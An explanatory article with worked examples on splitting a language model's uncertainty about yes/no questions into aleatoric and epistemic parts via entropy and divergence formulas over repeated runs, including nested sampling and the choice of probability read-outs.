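# Splitting a language model's uncertainty on yes/no questions into epistemic and aleatoric parts by repeated sampling

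## Why ask a language model the same yes/no question many times?

Uncertainty quantification measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. For a large language model, one common method is to ask the same question many times and look at how the answers vary. For yes/no questions, a formula from information theory can then split the total uncertainty into two parts. Researchers usually call the average uncertainty within each answer aleatoric, and the remainder, which comes from disagreement between the answers, epistemic.

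Suppose a language model is asked whether a fair coin will land heads on its next toss, and whether the home side won a particular lower-division football match in 1931. It answers each question twenty times, giving a probability of "yes" each time, and both sets of answers average 50%. Judged by the average alone, the model is equally unsure about both, even though the right local newspaper could settle the match and no amount of reading would improve on 50% for the coin.

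### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the event itself (the word derives from the Latin for dice). Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can in principle remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by setting a coin flip beside the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The possible answers are the same, and a person with no Swahili might reasonably give each of them 50% in both cases. A dictionary helps with only one of them. (It means head.)

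*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives examples closer to chatbots. It classes uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature as aleatoric because no amount of training data makes the weather certain. Its epistemic example is the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, which is 5. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 6, and training on the correct digit would remove the uncertainty.

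Some of the doubt in the weather example is epistemic too, because a new satellite image would narrow the forecast. Most real questions mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an example from earlier work in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be unsure of that estimate for lack of data. A single probability doesn't show how sure the forecaster is of it.

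### Binary entropy

Splitting uncertainty into parts requires a scale to measure it on. For a yes/no question the usual choice is binary entropy. If p is the probability of "yes", then

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The quantity −log p measures how surprising an outcome of probability p is, and h(p) is the average surprise over both answers when "yes" has probability p. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. If "yes" has probability 0.8, a "yes" carries 0.32 bits of surprise and a "no" carries 2.32, so the average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

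| Probability of "yes" | Binary entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.98 | 0.14 bits |

Entropy reaches its maximum of one bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. It is the same at 0.2 as at 0.8. The curve is quite flat in the middle and steep at the ends, so moving from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers entropy by 0.28 bits, while the shorter move from 0.8 to 0.98 lowers it by 0.58. Entropy measures only how spread out a probability is, so it is still just 0.14 bits when a model gives 98% to a false answer.

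The answers average 50% for both the coin and the football match, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit in each case. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual answers.

### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

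The effects of the draws compound, because each drawn word becomes part of the text that conditions every later draw. Suppose a model is working through the 1931 match and has just written "That season the club". It might give 60% to "struggled" as the next word and 40% to "thrived". A run that draws "struggled" will tend to reason its way to a low probability of a home win, and a run that draws "thrived" to a high one. The text a model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, and a long trace contains hundreds or thousands of such draws.

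*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation in a model's output to four sources: the input, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the token probabilities, and the procedure that picks tokens from them. Repeating an identical question to one model keeps the input and parameters fixed, so the variation comes from the spread in the token probabilities and the random selection of tokens, and it builds up over successive reasoning steps. Ou and colleagues also point out that different reasoning traces can reach the same answer by inconsistent routes. Samples that agree on an answer may therefore differ in their reasoning.

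Users can sometimes adjust the randomness through a setting called temperature. Low values favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. This should make every run identical, but runs on commercial services often differ. The AI company Thinking Machines explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. The result of a request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

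Users have little control over how much the answers of some recent models vary. Anthropic tells developers not to set a temperature for Claude Fable 5.2, and the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, is always on. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page gives similar limits for the earlier version, whose temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Anyone who samples such a model repeatedly can't raise or lower the variation to see what changes.

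### Runs, probabilities and votes

A run is one independent pass of the model on the question, including any reasoning it writes before answering. Each run starts without access to earlier answers, so asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation does not count as a second run.

For *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), a study of how uncertainty changes when a model sees less of the relevant text, researchers collected ten answers per question from GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.7. They sent each request separately. Asking for several completions at once would have been faster, but answers from one batch might resemble each other more than answers from separate requests.

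The per-run probability p_k is the probability of "yes" that run k reports or implies. Some runs give only a "yes" or "no", called a hard vote, which doesn't show how close the run came to the opposite answer. The mean prediction p̄ is the average of p_k over all K runs.

Here are four runs on each of the two opening questions, with invented numbers:

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean prediction |
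|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the coin land heads? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did the home side win? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Every run on the coin question gives a probability near one half, while each run on the match question clearly favors yes or no, but which one varies between runs. The split turns this difference into two numbers by comparing the entropy of the mean prediction with the average entropy of the separate runs.

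### What a user hopes to do with the split

The kind of uncertainty sometimes makes no difference. A person who must bet right now, at even odds, faces the same gamble whether the bet is on heads or on a home win. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision can't wait, but they reply that people can often refuse to decide, postpone the decision, or learn more first.

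According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), more training data will not help if the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, but better data or a better model could improve the prediction if epistemic uncertainty is high. For someone using a finished model, the equivalent of more data is usually a search or a document. If the runs contradict each other about the 1931 match, the question is hopefully worth looking up. If they all give 50% for the coin, a search wastes time and money, and it is more sensible to hedge (stake less, or prepare for both outcomes) or decline to answer.

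Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, apply the same idea to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as web search. When a model lacks a fact, they recommend that it retrieve the fact or defer to someone else. They count an ambiguous instruction as aleatoric and recommend asking the user what they meant. That label fits poorly with the idea of irreducible chance, since the user can clear up the ambiguity, but the distinction still helps an agent decide what to do. A web search won't reveal which meaning the user intended, and an agent with only a single uncertainty score can't tell whether to search or ask.

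Abstaining is the easiest of these uses to test. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) had a classifier abstain on the cases where it was least certain and plotted its accuracy on the rest. If the uncertainty score is informative, accuracy should rise as the classifier abstains on more cases, whereas abstaining at random would leave accuracy flat. They tested the score indirectly because data sets almost never record how uncertain a prediction should have been. The lack of such records also makes it hard to check whether a method has divided uncertainty correctly into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

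### Where the split comes from

The split is older than today's language models and began as a way to spend less on labelling. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a human should label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes how a program that picks the examples it is most uncertain about keeps choosing ones whose labels are noisy, and so learns very little from them.

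Houlsby and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, starts from a Bayesian model, which keeps a range of possible parameter settings and weights each by how well it fits the data so far. This weighted range is called the posterior. The program looks for examples on which the overall prediction is uncertain but each setting's own prediction is confident. That can only happen if those predictions conflict, so a label will rule some of the settings out.

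Directly measuring how much the program would learn from a label requires computing the entropy of all its parameters, which is usually intractable. Houlsby and colleagues showed that the same quantity equals a difference between entropies of the answer, which are values of h(p) when the answer is yes or no.

The quantity is an instance of mutual information, which measures how much learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) credits a 2016 work by Gal with introducing it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) then set out the full split for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. It measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average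 entropy at fixed weights, and epistemic uncertainty as the total entropy minus this average.

One test used a toy problem with 750 unevenly spaced data points and varying amounts of noise. Epistemic uncertainty was high where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not distinguish those regions. On three toy problems, choosing new training data by epistemic rather than total uncertainty improved predictions on two and made little difference on the third.

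Malinin and Gales brought the approach to models that generate text in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020). They used an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, and treated disagreement among its members as a sign of a lack of knowledge. Training several copies of a modern language model is very expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. Lin and colleagues recount that some train several small add-on modules for one large model. Others query a single model repeatedly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such method, which first uses multiple queries to clarify the question, then attributes the remaining uncertainty to the model's lack of knowledge.

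The uncertainty formula can be applied to twenty runs of one chatbot as readily as to twenty neural networks. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for a finite set of predictions, the results depend only on the predictions and not on how they were produced. In Houlsby's and Depeweg's work, however, the model's parameters varied, and their spread reflected what the training data had left open. Repeated runs keep the parameters fixed and vary the random draws, so calling their disagreement "epistemic" requires a separate justification.

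## How is the split computed, and why do the parts add up?

The split takes five steps. Here they are for the football match, where the four runs gave 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1.

1. Ask the question K times and record the per-run probabilities p_1 to p_K.
2. Average them to get the mean prediction p̄, which is 0.5.
3. Compute the total uncertainty h(p̄), which is 1 bit.
4. Compute h(p_k) for each run and average the results. The runs at 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.469 bits each and the runs at 0.2 and 0.8 have 0.722, so the aleatoric term is 0.595 bits.
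5. Subtract the aleatoric term from the total. The epistemic term is 1 − 0.595 = 0.405 bits.

In one line, with Σ for a sum over the runs:

epistemic term = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(p_k).

The total and the aleatoric term are computed from the same probabilities with the same entropy function, but the averaging happens at different steps. The total is the entropy of the average probability, while the aleatoric term is the average of the entropies from each run. Neither calculation uses the correct answer to the question. If a run gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the 0 × log 0 term in its entropy counts as zero. Most software uses natural logarithms, so the results are in nats.

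Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, applied the same steps to image classifiers, including one that distinguished cats from dogs. They passed each picture through a single trained network many times, randomly switching off different units each time. Each pass counted as one run and gave slightly different probabilities.

### Three sets of five runs

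The mean prediction is 0.5 in each of these invented sets, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit.

| Set | Per-run probabilities | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Scattered | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.841 bits | 0.159 bits |
| Polarised | 0.02, 0.02, 0.5, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.313 bits | 0.687 bits |

The runs in the scattered set range from 20% to 80%, but the epistemic term is only 16% of the total because the entropy curve is flat in the middle. A run at 20% still has 0.722 bits of entropy, and a run at 30% has 0.881, so the average entropy stays high. The epistemic term dominates only when some runs are near 0% and others are near 100%.

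Four of the polarised runs are confident, and together they add only 0.113 bits to the aleatoric term. The run at 0.5 adds another 0.2 bits. Five certain answers can't divide evenly between yes and no, so any five runs with a mean of 0.5 must have some aleatoric uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues proved that, with two possible answers and a fixed sum of probabilities across the runs, the aleatoric term is lowest when at most one run has a probability other than 0 or 1. The most extreme set of five with a mean of 0.5 is therefore 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, which has an aleatoric term of 0.2 bits and an epistemic term of 0.8 bits. With an even number of runs, the epistemic term can reach the full 1 bit if half the runs are at 0 and half are at 1.

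### The remainder as a measure of disagreement

The parts add up trivially because step 5 defines the epistemic term as the total minus the aleatoric term. The split is still interesting because that difference equals a quantity that one can compute run by run, without subtracting anything from the total.

That something is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two yes/no distributions that give "yes" the probabilities p and q, it is

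D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q can change its value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. For example, D(0.98‖0.5) is 0.86 bits, but D(0.5‖0.98) is 1.84 bits.

Now measure how far each run is from the mean prediction, by putting p_k in place of p and p̄ in place of q. Separating the logarithms gives

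D(p_k‖p̄) = −h(p_k) − p_k log p̄ − (1 − p_k) log(1 − p̄).

Then average both sides over the runs. The first term on the right becomes minus the aleatoric term. In the other two terms the logarithms are the same for every run, so averaging only turns p_k into p̄, which leaves −p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄). This is h(p̄), the total uncertainty. Therefore

(1/K) Σ D(p_k‖p̄) = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(p_k),

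and the right-hand side is the epistemic term.

The scattered set confirms this. The divergences of its five runs from 0.5 are 0.278, 0.119, 0, 0.119 and 0.278 bits, and their average is 0.159 bits. A divergence D(p‖q) is infinite if q is zero and p is not, but that can't happen here because the mean prediction is zero only if every run reports zero.

This average is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the runs. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of the distributions. With two possible answers, it always lies between 0 and 1 bit.

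*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) traces this quantity to a 1998 work by McCallum and Nigam on query by committee, a form of active learning in which several models vote on which example to label next. McCallum and Nigam computed the quantity as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, without the Bayesian model that Houlsby and colleagues later used.

### Why the epistemic term is never negative

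The subtraction in step 5 can't give a negative amount of disagreement, because the entropy curve is concave.

The binary entropy function is concave, meaning that it bends downward everywhere. In nats, its second derivative is −1/(p(1 − p)), which is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Draw the straight line that touches the curve at p̄. Since the curve bends downward, it lies below this tangent everywhere except at the point where they touch. At p_k, the height of the tangent is

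h(p̄) + h′(p̄)(p_k − p̄),

where h′(p̄) is the slope of the curve at p̄. Average this height over all the runs. The deviations p_k − p̄ sum to zero, because p̄ is the mean, so the second piece vanishes and the average height of the tangent is h(p̄). The average height of the curve at the same points is the aleatoric term. So the aleatoric term can't exceed the total, and it equals the total only when every run reports the same probability. Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality.

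The vertical drop from the tangent to the curve at p_k equals D(p_k‖p̄), the amount run k contributes. When the mean prediction is 0.5, the tangent is a flat line at 1 bit and each run contributes 1 − h(p_k). In the polarised set, the four confident runs contribute 0.859 bits each and the run at 0.5 contributes nothing. Averaging over the five runs gives the 0.687 bits in the table.

The inequality holds for the average over runs, but a single run's uncertainty can exceed the total. For example, if three runs give predictions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5, the mean prediction is 0.18 and the total uncertainty is 0.68 bits. The last run alone has an uncertainty of 1 bit, but the average over the three runs is 0.43 bits.

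### How much the run reveals about the answer

The epistemic term is also the mutual information between an answer and the run that produced it. Suppose we pick one of the K runs at random, then draw "yes" with the probability that run reported. The answer is "yes" with probability p̄, so its uncertainty is h(p̄) if we don't know which run was picked. Learning that it was run k changes the uncertainty to h(p_k), which averages to the aleatoric term. The epistemic term is therefore the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer from knowing the run. Christensen and colleagues define it this way for any finite set of predictions.

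Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the answer removes as much uncertainty about the run as learning the run removes about the answer. In the polarised set, the five runs start out equally likely, so the uncertainty about which one was picked is log₂ 5, or 2.322 bits. If the answer is "yes", each run's probability becomes proportional to the probability it gave to "yes". The two runs at 0.98 now have a probability of 0.392 each, the run at 0.5 stays at 0.2, and the two at 0.02 fall to 0.008 each. The entropy of these five probabilities is 1.635 bits, so the answer has removed 0.687 bits of uncertainty about the run. A "no" removes the same amount, but the runs at 0.02 become the likely ones and the runs at 0.98 the unlikely ones.

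In the identical set, by contrast, either answer leaves all five runs equally likely. Similarly, a label in active learning doesn't rule out any candidate settings when they all make the same prediction.

### The cost of forecasting with the average

A forecaster's log loss is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.98 has a loss of 0.03 bits, and a forecast of 0.02 has a loss of 5.64 bits.

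Suppose one of the K runs gives the true probability of "yes", but the forecaster doesn't know which, and each is equally likely. If the true probability is p_k and the forecaster uses the mean prediction p̄, the expected loss is −p_k log p̄ − (1 − p_k) log(1 − p̄). If the forecaster used p_k instead, the expected loss would be h(p_k). The difference is D(p_k‖p̄), and its average over the runs is the epistemic term, which is therefore the expected extra loss from forecasting with the mean instead of the true probability.

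For the polarised set, a forecast of 0.5 always has an expected loss of 1 bit. If the true probability is 0.98 or 0.02, knowing it would reduce the expected loss by 0.859 bits, to 0.141. If the true probability is 0.5, knowing it would not reduce the loss. Four of the set's five values give the 0.859-bit reduction and one gives none, so the average reduction is 0.687 bits.

The mean is also the best forecast when the forecaster doesn't know which run is right, because any other forecast q adds D(p̄‖q) to the expected loss. For the scattered set, forecasting 0.7 instead of 0.5 adds 0.126 bits.

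Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) base the whole split on this idea in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They define total uncertainty as the lowest expected loss a forecaster can reach knowing only the distribution of candidate probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the forecaster learned which candidate was true, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. With log loss, these definitions give the entropies above, and with squared error they give a split into variances.

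This reading helps someone who has to act on a forecast, since it expresses the disagreement between runs as a loss. But it depends heavily on the assumption that one of the runs is correct. If all five runs give 0.98 and the true probability is 0.5, the epistemic term is zero, yet the forecast's average loss is 1.84 bits higher than that of the best forecast. The identity between the entropies and the divergences holds arithmetically for any set of runs, but the epistemic term can be interpreted as avoidable loss only to the extent that the runs are a fair sample of what the truth might be.

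### A shortcut when the runs are close together

The exact formula is easy to compute, but it doesn't make clear how the epistemic term depends on the spread of the runs. When the runs lie close together, a simpler expression shows this directly.

Close to p̄, a parabola with the same height, slope and curvature follows the entropy curve well:

h(p_k) ≈ h(p̄) + h′(p̄)(p_k − p̄) − (p_k − p̄)² / (2p̄(1 − p̄)).

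The last term comes from half the second derivative, −1/(p̄(1 − p̄)). Averaging over the runs removes the slope term, as before, and turns the squared deviations into their mean, which is the variance of the runs, Var(p_k). Subtracting the result from h(p̄) leaves

epistemic term ≈ Var(p_k) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)) nats.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtain this expression for a well-specified model trained on a large amount of data, and credit the two-answer form to MacKay (1992). Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive a version for any number of answers. They wanted to know which diagnosis accounted for a model's uncertainty when it graded diabetic eye disease, since missing a severe case is much worse than a false alarm. In their version, each answer contributes its variance divided by twice its mean probability. With two answers,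 "yes" and "no" have the same variance, and their contributions add up to the formula above.

The scattered set is a reasonable test of the shortcut. Its deviations from the mean are −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, so the variance is 0.26/5 = 0.052. Dividing by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.104 nats, or 0.150 bits. The exact value is 0.159 bits, so the shortcut is about 5% too low, a fairly small error for runs that range from 0.2 to 0.8. Adding the next term in the series raises the estimate to 0.158.

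The variance here divides by the number of runs, because the identity concerns only those runs. Correcting for a small number of runs is a separate problem. Toure and Stephens make a standard correction for this by dividing by one less than the number of runs, which would give 0.188 bits for the same set.

For the polarised set, the shortcut gives 0.532 bits, while the exact value is 0.687. The shortcut is necessarily too low when disagreement is extreme. Toure and Stephens point out that the variance of a probability can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄), so the shortcut can't exceed half a nat, or 0.72 bits. The true value is 1 bit when half the runs report 0 and half report 1.

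### Why the same spread counts for more near 0 or 1

The factor 1/(2p̄(1 − p̄)) in the shortcut is smallest at p̄ = 0.5, where it equals 2, and grows without limit as p̄ approaches 0 or 1. The same spread therefore produces a larger epistemic term when p̄ is near either end.

If two runs give probabilities ten percentage points apart, the variance is the same wherever those probabilities lie, but the exact epistemic term is not. It is 0.007 bits for probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.037 bits, about five times as much, for 0.01 and 0.11.

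The reason is easier to see in odds. Going from 0.45 to 0.55 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.5, from slightly below even to slightly above. Going from 0.01 to 0.11 multiplies them by about 12, from 1 to 99 to roughly 1 to 8. An insurer would charge about 1.2 times as much to cover the event at 55% as at 45%, but eleven times as much at 11% as at 1%.

There is also a statistical reason. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives the general rule that the divergence between two nearby distributions is about half the squared difference between their parameters, multiplied by the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how much an observation tells us about the parameter. For a yes/no event with probability p, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a single outcome does more to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from 0.11 than 0.45 from 0.55. Substituting this rule into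 the average of D(p_k‖p̄) gives the shortcut again.

An earlier approximation by Smith and Gal misses this effect. It expands the logarithm instead of the entropy function, and its leading term is the sum of the variances of the answer probabilities. For yes/no questions this is 2 × Var(p_k), which agrees with the shortcut when the mean prediction is 0.5 but is too small at other means. For the runs at 0.01 and 0.11 it gives 0.007 bits, the same as for the pair in the middle, while the weighted shortcut gives 0.032 bits.

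The shortcut is less reliable when the mean is near 0 or 1, particularly if one run is far from the rest. For four runs at 0.01 and one at 0.26, the mean is 0.06, as for the pair just above, and the shortcut gives 0.128 bits against an exact value of 0.097. To flag such cases, Toure and Stephens divide the lopsidedness of the runs (their average cubed deviation from the mean) by three times the mean multiplied by the variance. They advise caution when this ratio is above 0.3, and here it is 0.83. Adding the next term of the series makes the estimate worse in this example, lowering it to 0.028 bits. The exact formula needs only the same five numbers, so there is little reason to use the shortcut for an actual measurement.

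The same spread in predictions adds more to the epistemic term when the mean is near 0 or 1, but there is also less room for spread there. The epistemic term can't exceed the total uncertainty, because the aleatoric term can't be negative. At a mean prediction of 0.06 the total is 0.33 bits, so the epistemic term can be at most 0.33 bits, even if every run reports either 0 or 1.

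## What must each run report for the split to mean anything?

The formula needs a probability from every run, and we can get one from a language model in several ways. Two of the simplest always assign all the uncertainty to the same part, epistemic or aleatoric, whatever the question.

### All epistemic or all aleatoric

Suppose ten runs answer only "yes" or "no", and six of them answer yes. Each answer enters the formula as a probability of 1 or 0, and the entropy is zero at both, so the aleatoric term is zero. The mean prediction is 0.6, so the total uncertainty is h(0.6) = 0.971 bits, all of which counts as epistemic. The aleatoric term is zero for every question answered this way. If a model guesses at random whether a fair coin will land heads, about half of its runs answer yes, and the formula gives roughly one bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty.

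The opposite happens if the model answers without reasoning and the researcher records the probability it gives to "yes" as the next token. The model computes this probability before any random draw, so every run returns the same value, apart from small rounding differences. If that value is 0.6, the total uncertainty is again 0.971 bits, but the epistemic term is zero and all of it counts as aleatoric, even for the 1931 football match.

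The same model can give both results on the same question. Ten draws from that probability of 0.6 give about six votes for yes, so all 0.971 bits are labeled epistemic if the researcher recorded the votes, or aleatoric if they recorded the probability.

The constant number may also have little to do with the question. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two older open models the hospital records of 660 patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337. The split would assign every patient 0.91 or 0.92 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, whether or not they had the condition.

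### Why more votes don't help

Collecting a million votes instead of ten would not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if each reasoning trace yields only one vote. Suppose that after each trace the model has some probability p of answering yes, and that p varies from trace to trace. E[p] is the average of p over all the traces the model might write.

A vote from a randomly drawn trace is "yes" with probability E[p]. The runs are independent, so any particular sequence of K votes with s yeses has probability

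E[p]^s × (1 − E[p])^(K−s).

The number of yes votes therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in K tosses of one coin that lands heads with probability E[p]. This distribution depends on the mean of p but not its spread. Two models with the same mean produce every possible set of votes with the same probability, so no calculation on the votes can tell them apart.

For example, suppose every trace leaves model A with a 60% chance of answering yes, while 60% of model B's traces make it certain of yes and the other 40% make it certain of no. Each model has a 0.251 probability of giving exactly six yeses in ten answers. In that case the formula gives an epistemic term of 0.971 bits for both models, although the true value is zero for model A and 0.971 bits for model B.

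*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with X-rays. A program gives a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bad break and half clearly not, but the program doesn't distinguish between them. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels divide evenly in both cases. A second, independent opinion on each scan distinguishes the two cases, because doctors disagree about ambiguous scans and agree about clear ones.

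### Several answers from one trace

Nested sampling applies this remedy to a language model:

1. Let the model write a reasoning trace, and stop it before the answer.
2. Give the question and that trace back to the model M times, and collect M independent answers.
3. Repeat with K different traces.

The share of yeses among the M answers estimates p for that trace. Two answers per trace are already enough to determine the variance of p. For a given trace, both answers are "yes" with probability p². Over all traces, the probability of a double yes is therefore E[p²], and since a single answer is "yes" with probability E[p],

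Var(p) = P(both yes) − P(yes)².

If every X-ray is ambiguous, both answers are yes in a quarter of the pairs, and the variance is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. If every X-ray is clear, both answers are yes in half of the pairs, and the variance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the largest possible value.

Suppose that 100 traces with two answers each give 45 double yeses, 25 double noes and 30 mixed pairs. If we treat these shares as exact probabilities, P(yes) is 0.6 and the variance of p is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. The variance of a single yes/no answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from disagreement between traces and 0.15 from uncertainty within them.

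The entropy split needs more than two answers per trace. If half the traces have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.9, the mean is 0.6, the variance is 0.09 and the epistemic term is 0.296 bits. If 64% have p = 0.375 and 36% have p = 1, the mean and variance are the same, but the epistemic term is 0.360 bits. Two answers per trace can't distinguish these cases, because they only provide estimates of the mean and variance.

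*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the general rule with many coins, each flipped t times. If p is a coin's probability of heads, the counts depend only on the averages across coins of p, p² and so on up to p^t. More coins make the estimates of those averages more precise but give no further information. Similarly, extra traces can't fully make up for too few answers per trace. Putting shares calculated from few answers straight into the entropy formula also tends to exaggerate the epistemic term.

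### Where to stop the trace

Nested sampling also requires choosing how much of the trace to hold fixed, and that choice changes the split. In the earlier example, the model writes "That season the club" and continues with "struggled" 60% of the time and "thrived" 40% of the time. Suppose it answers yes in 20% of the runs with "struggled" and 90% of the runs with "thrived", and that each finished trace fully determines the answer. The mean predicted probability of yes is then 0.48.

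| Text held fixed | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.999 bits | 0 bits |
| Everything up to "struggled" or "thrived" | 0.621 bits | 0.378 bits |
| The finished trace | 0 bits | 0.999 bits |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. Fixing more text can only lower the average entropy of the answer, so a later cut moves uncertainty from the aleatoric column to the epistemic column. The degenerate cases above are the earliest and latest possible cuts.

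This rule assumes that the model continues reasoning from the cut. Forcing it to answer immediately gives a different probability, whose entropy can rise as the trace grows. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) took step-by-step solutions to maths problems and measured a separate model's uncertainty over the answer after each step. The entropy fell steadily for correct solutions, but was typically flat or rising for wrong solutions to the harder kinds of problem.

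Stopping just before the final answer usually comes close to the last row of the table. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step at which a model, if prompted for an answer, already gave its final one. Across five reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, on maths problems, confidence in the final answer mostly stayed near its starting level until a single sentence moved it close to its final level. In Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, that sentence often came within the first quarter of the trace.

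Most of this evidence comes from problems with a definite answer. If a trace ends with the conclusion that a football match is a toss-up, the answer may well still be open. But the formula doesn't specify where to cut the traces, so anyone who reports a split from nested sampling should also report where the traces stopped.

### Four ways to read a probability

| Read-out | What it requires | How it fails |
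|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token after reasoning | Token probabilities | Moves towards 0 or 1 once the answer is in the trace |
| Share of yeses among several answers to one trace | A way to resume from a fixed trace | Moves towards 0 or 1 in the same way, and takes few distinct values |
| Probability stated in words | Only the reply | Rounded, sometimes ambiguous, and can conflict with the model's decisions |
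| Average over the numbers the model might state | Token probabilities for the digits | Likely to bunch around a number already in the trace |

**The answer token.** The usual calculation divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", because the model also gives a little probability to other tokens. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) note in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that some commercial services don't return token probabilities.

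Even when the probabilities are available, reasoning can make them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. On a set of visual maths problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the score for the answer's probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The probability rose for wrong answers as well as right ones.

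To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions where the model's answer appeared in its trace. They masked every mention of that answer and recomputed its probability. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model reached without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that the model was largely repeating its own text. The test was less conclusive on the maths problems, where masking random tokens also had a large effect.

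This inflation affects the split much as hard voting does. If six runs give 0.98 and four give 0.02, the epistemic term is 0.83 of the total 0.97 bits, even if the reasoning in each run was doubtful. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that a reasoning step can make a model more certain without making the right answer more probable. In their tests on sixteen open models, drops in entropy coincided with rises in the probability of the right answer more reliably after fine-tuning than before.

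The probability that a model answers yes can also differ from the probability of the event. Suppose a model knows that a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. Asked whether the next toss will be heads, it might sensibly answer yes on every run. The yes token then has a probability near 1 and the votes are unanimous, so the calculated total uncertainty is near zero even though the coin lands tails 40% of the time.

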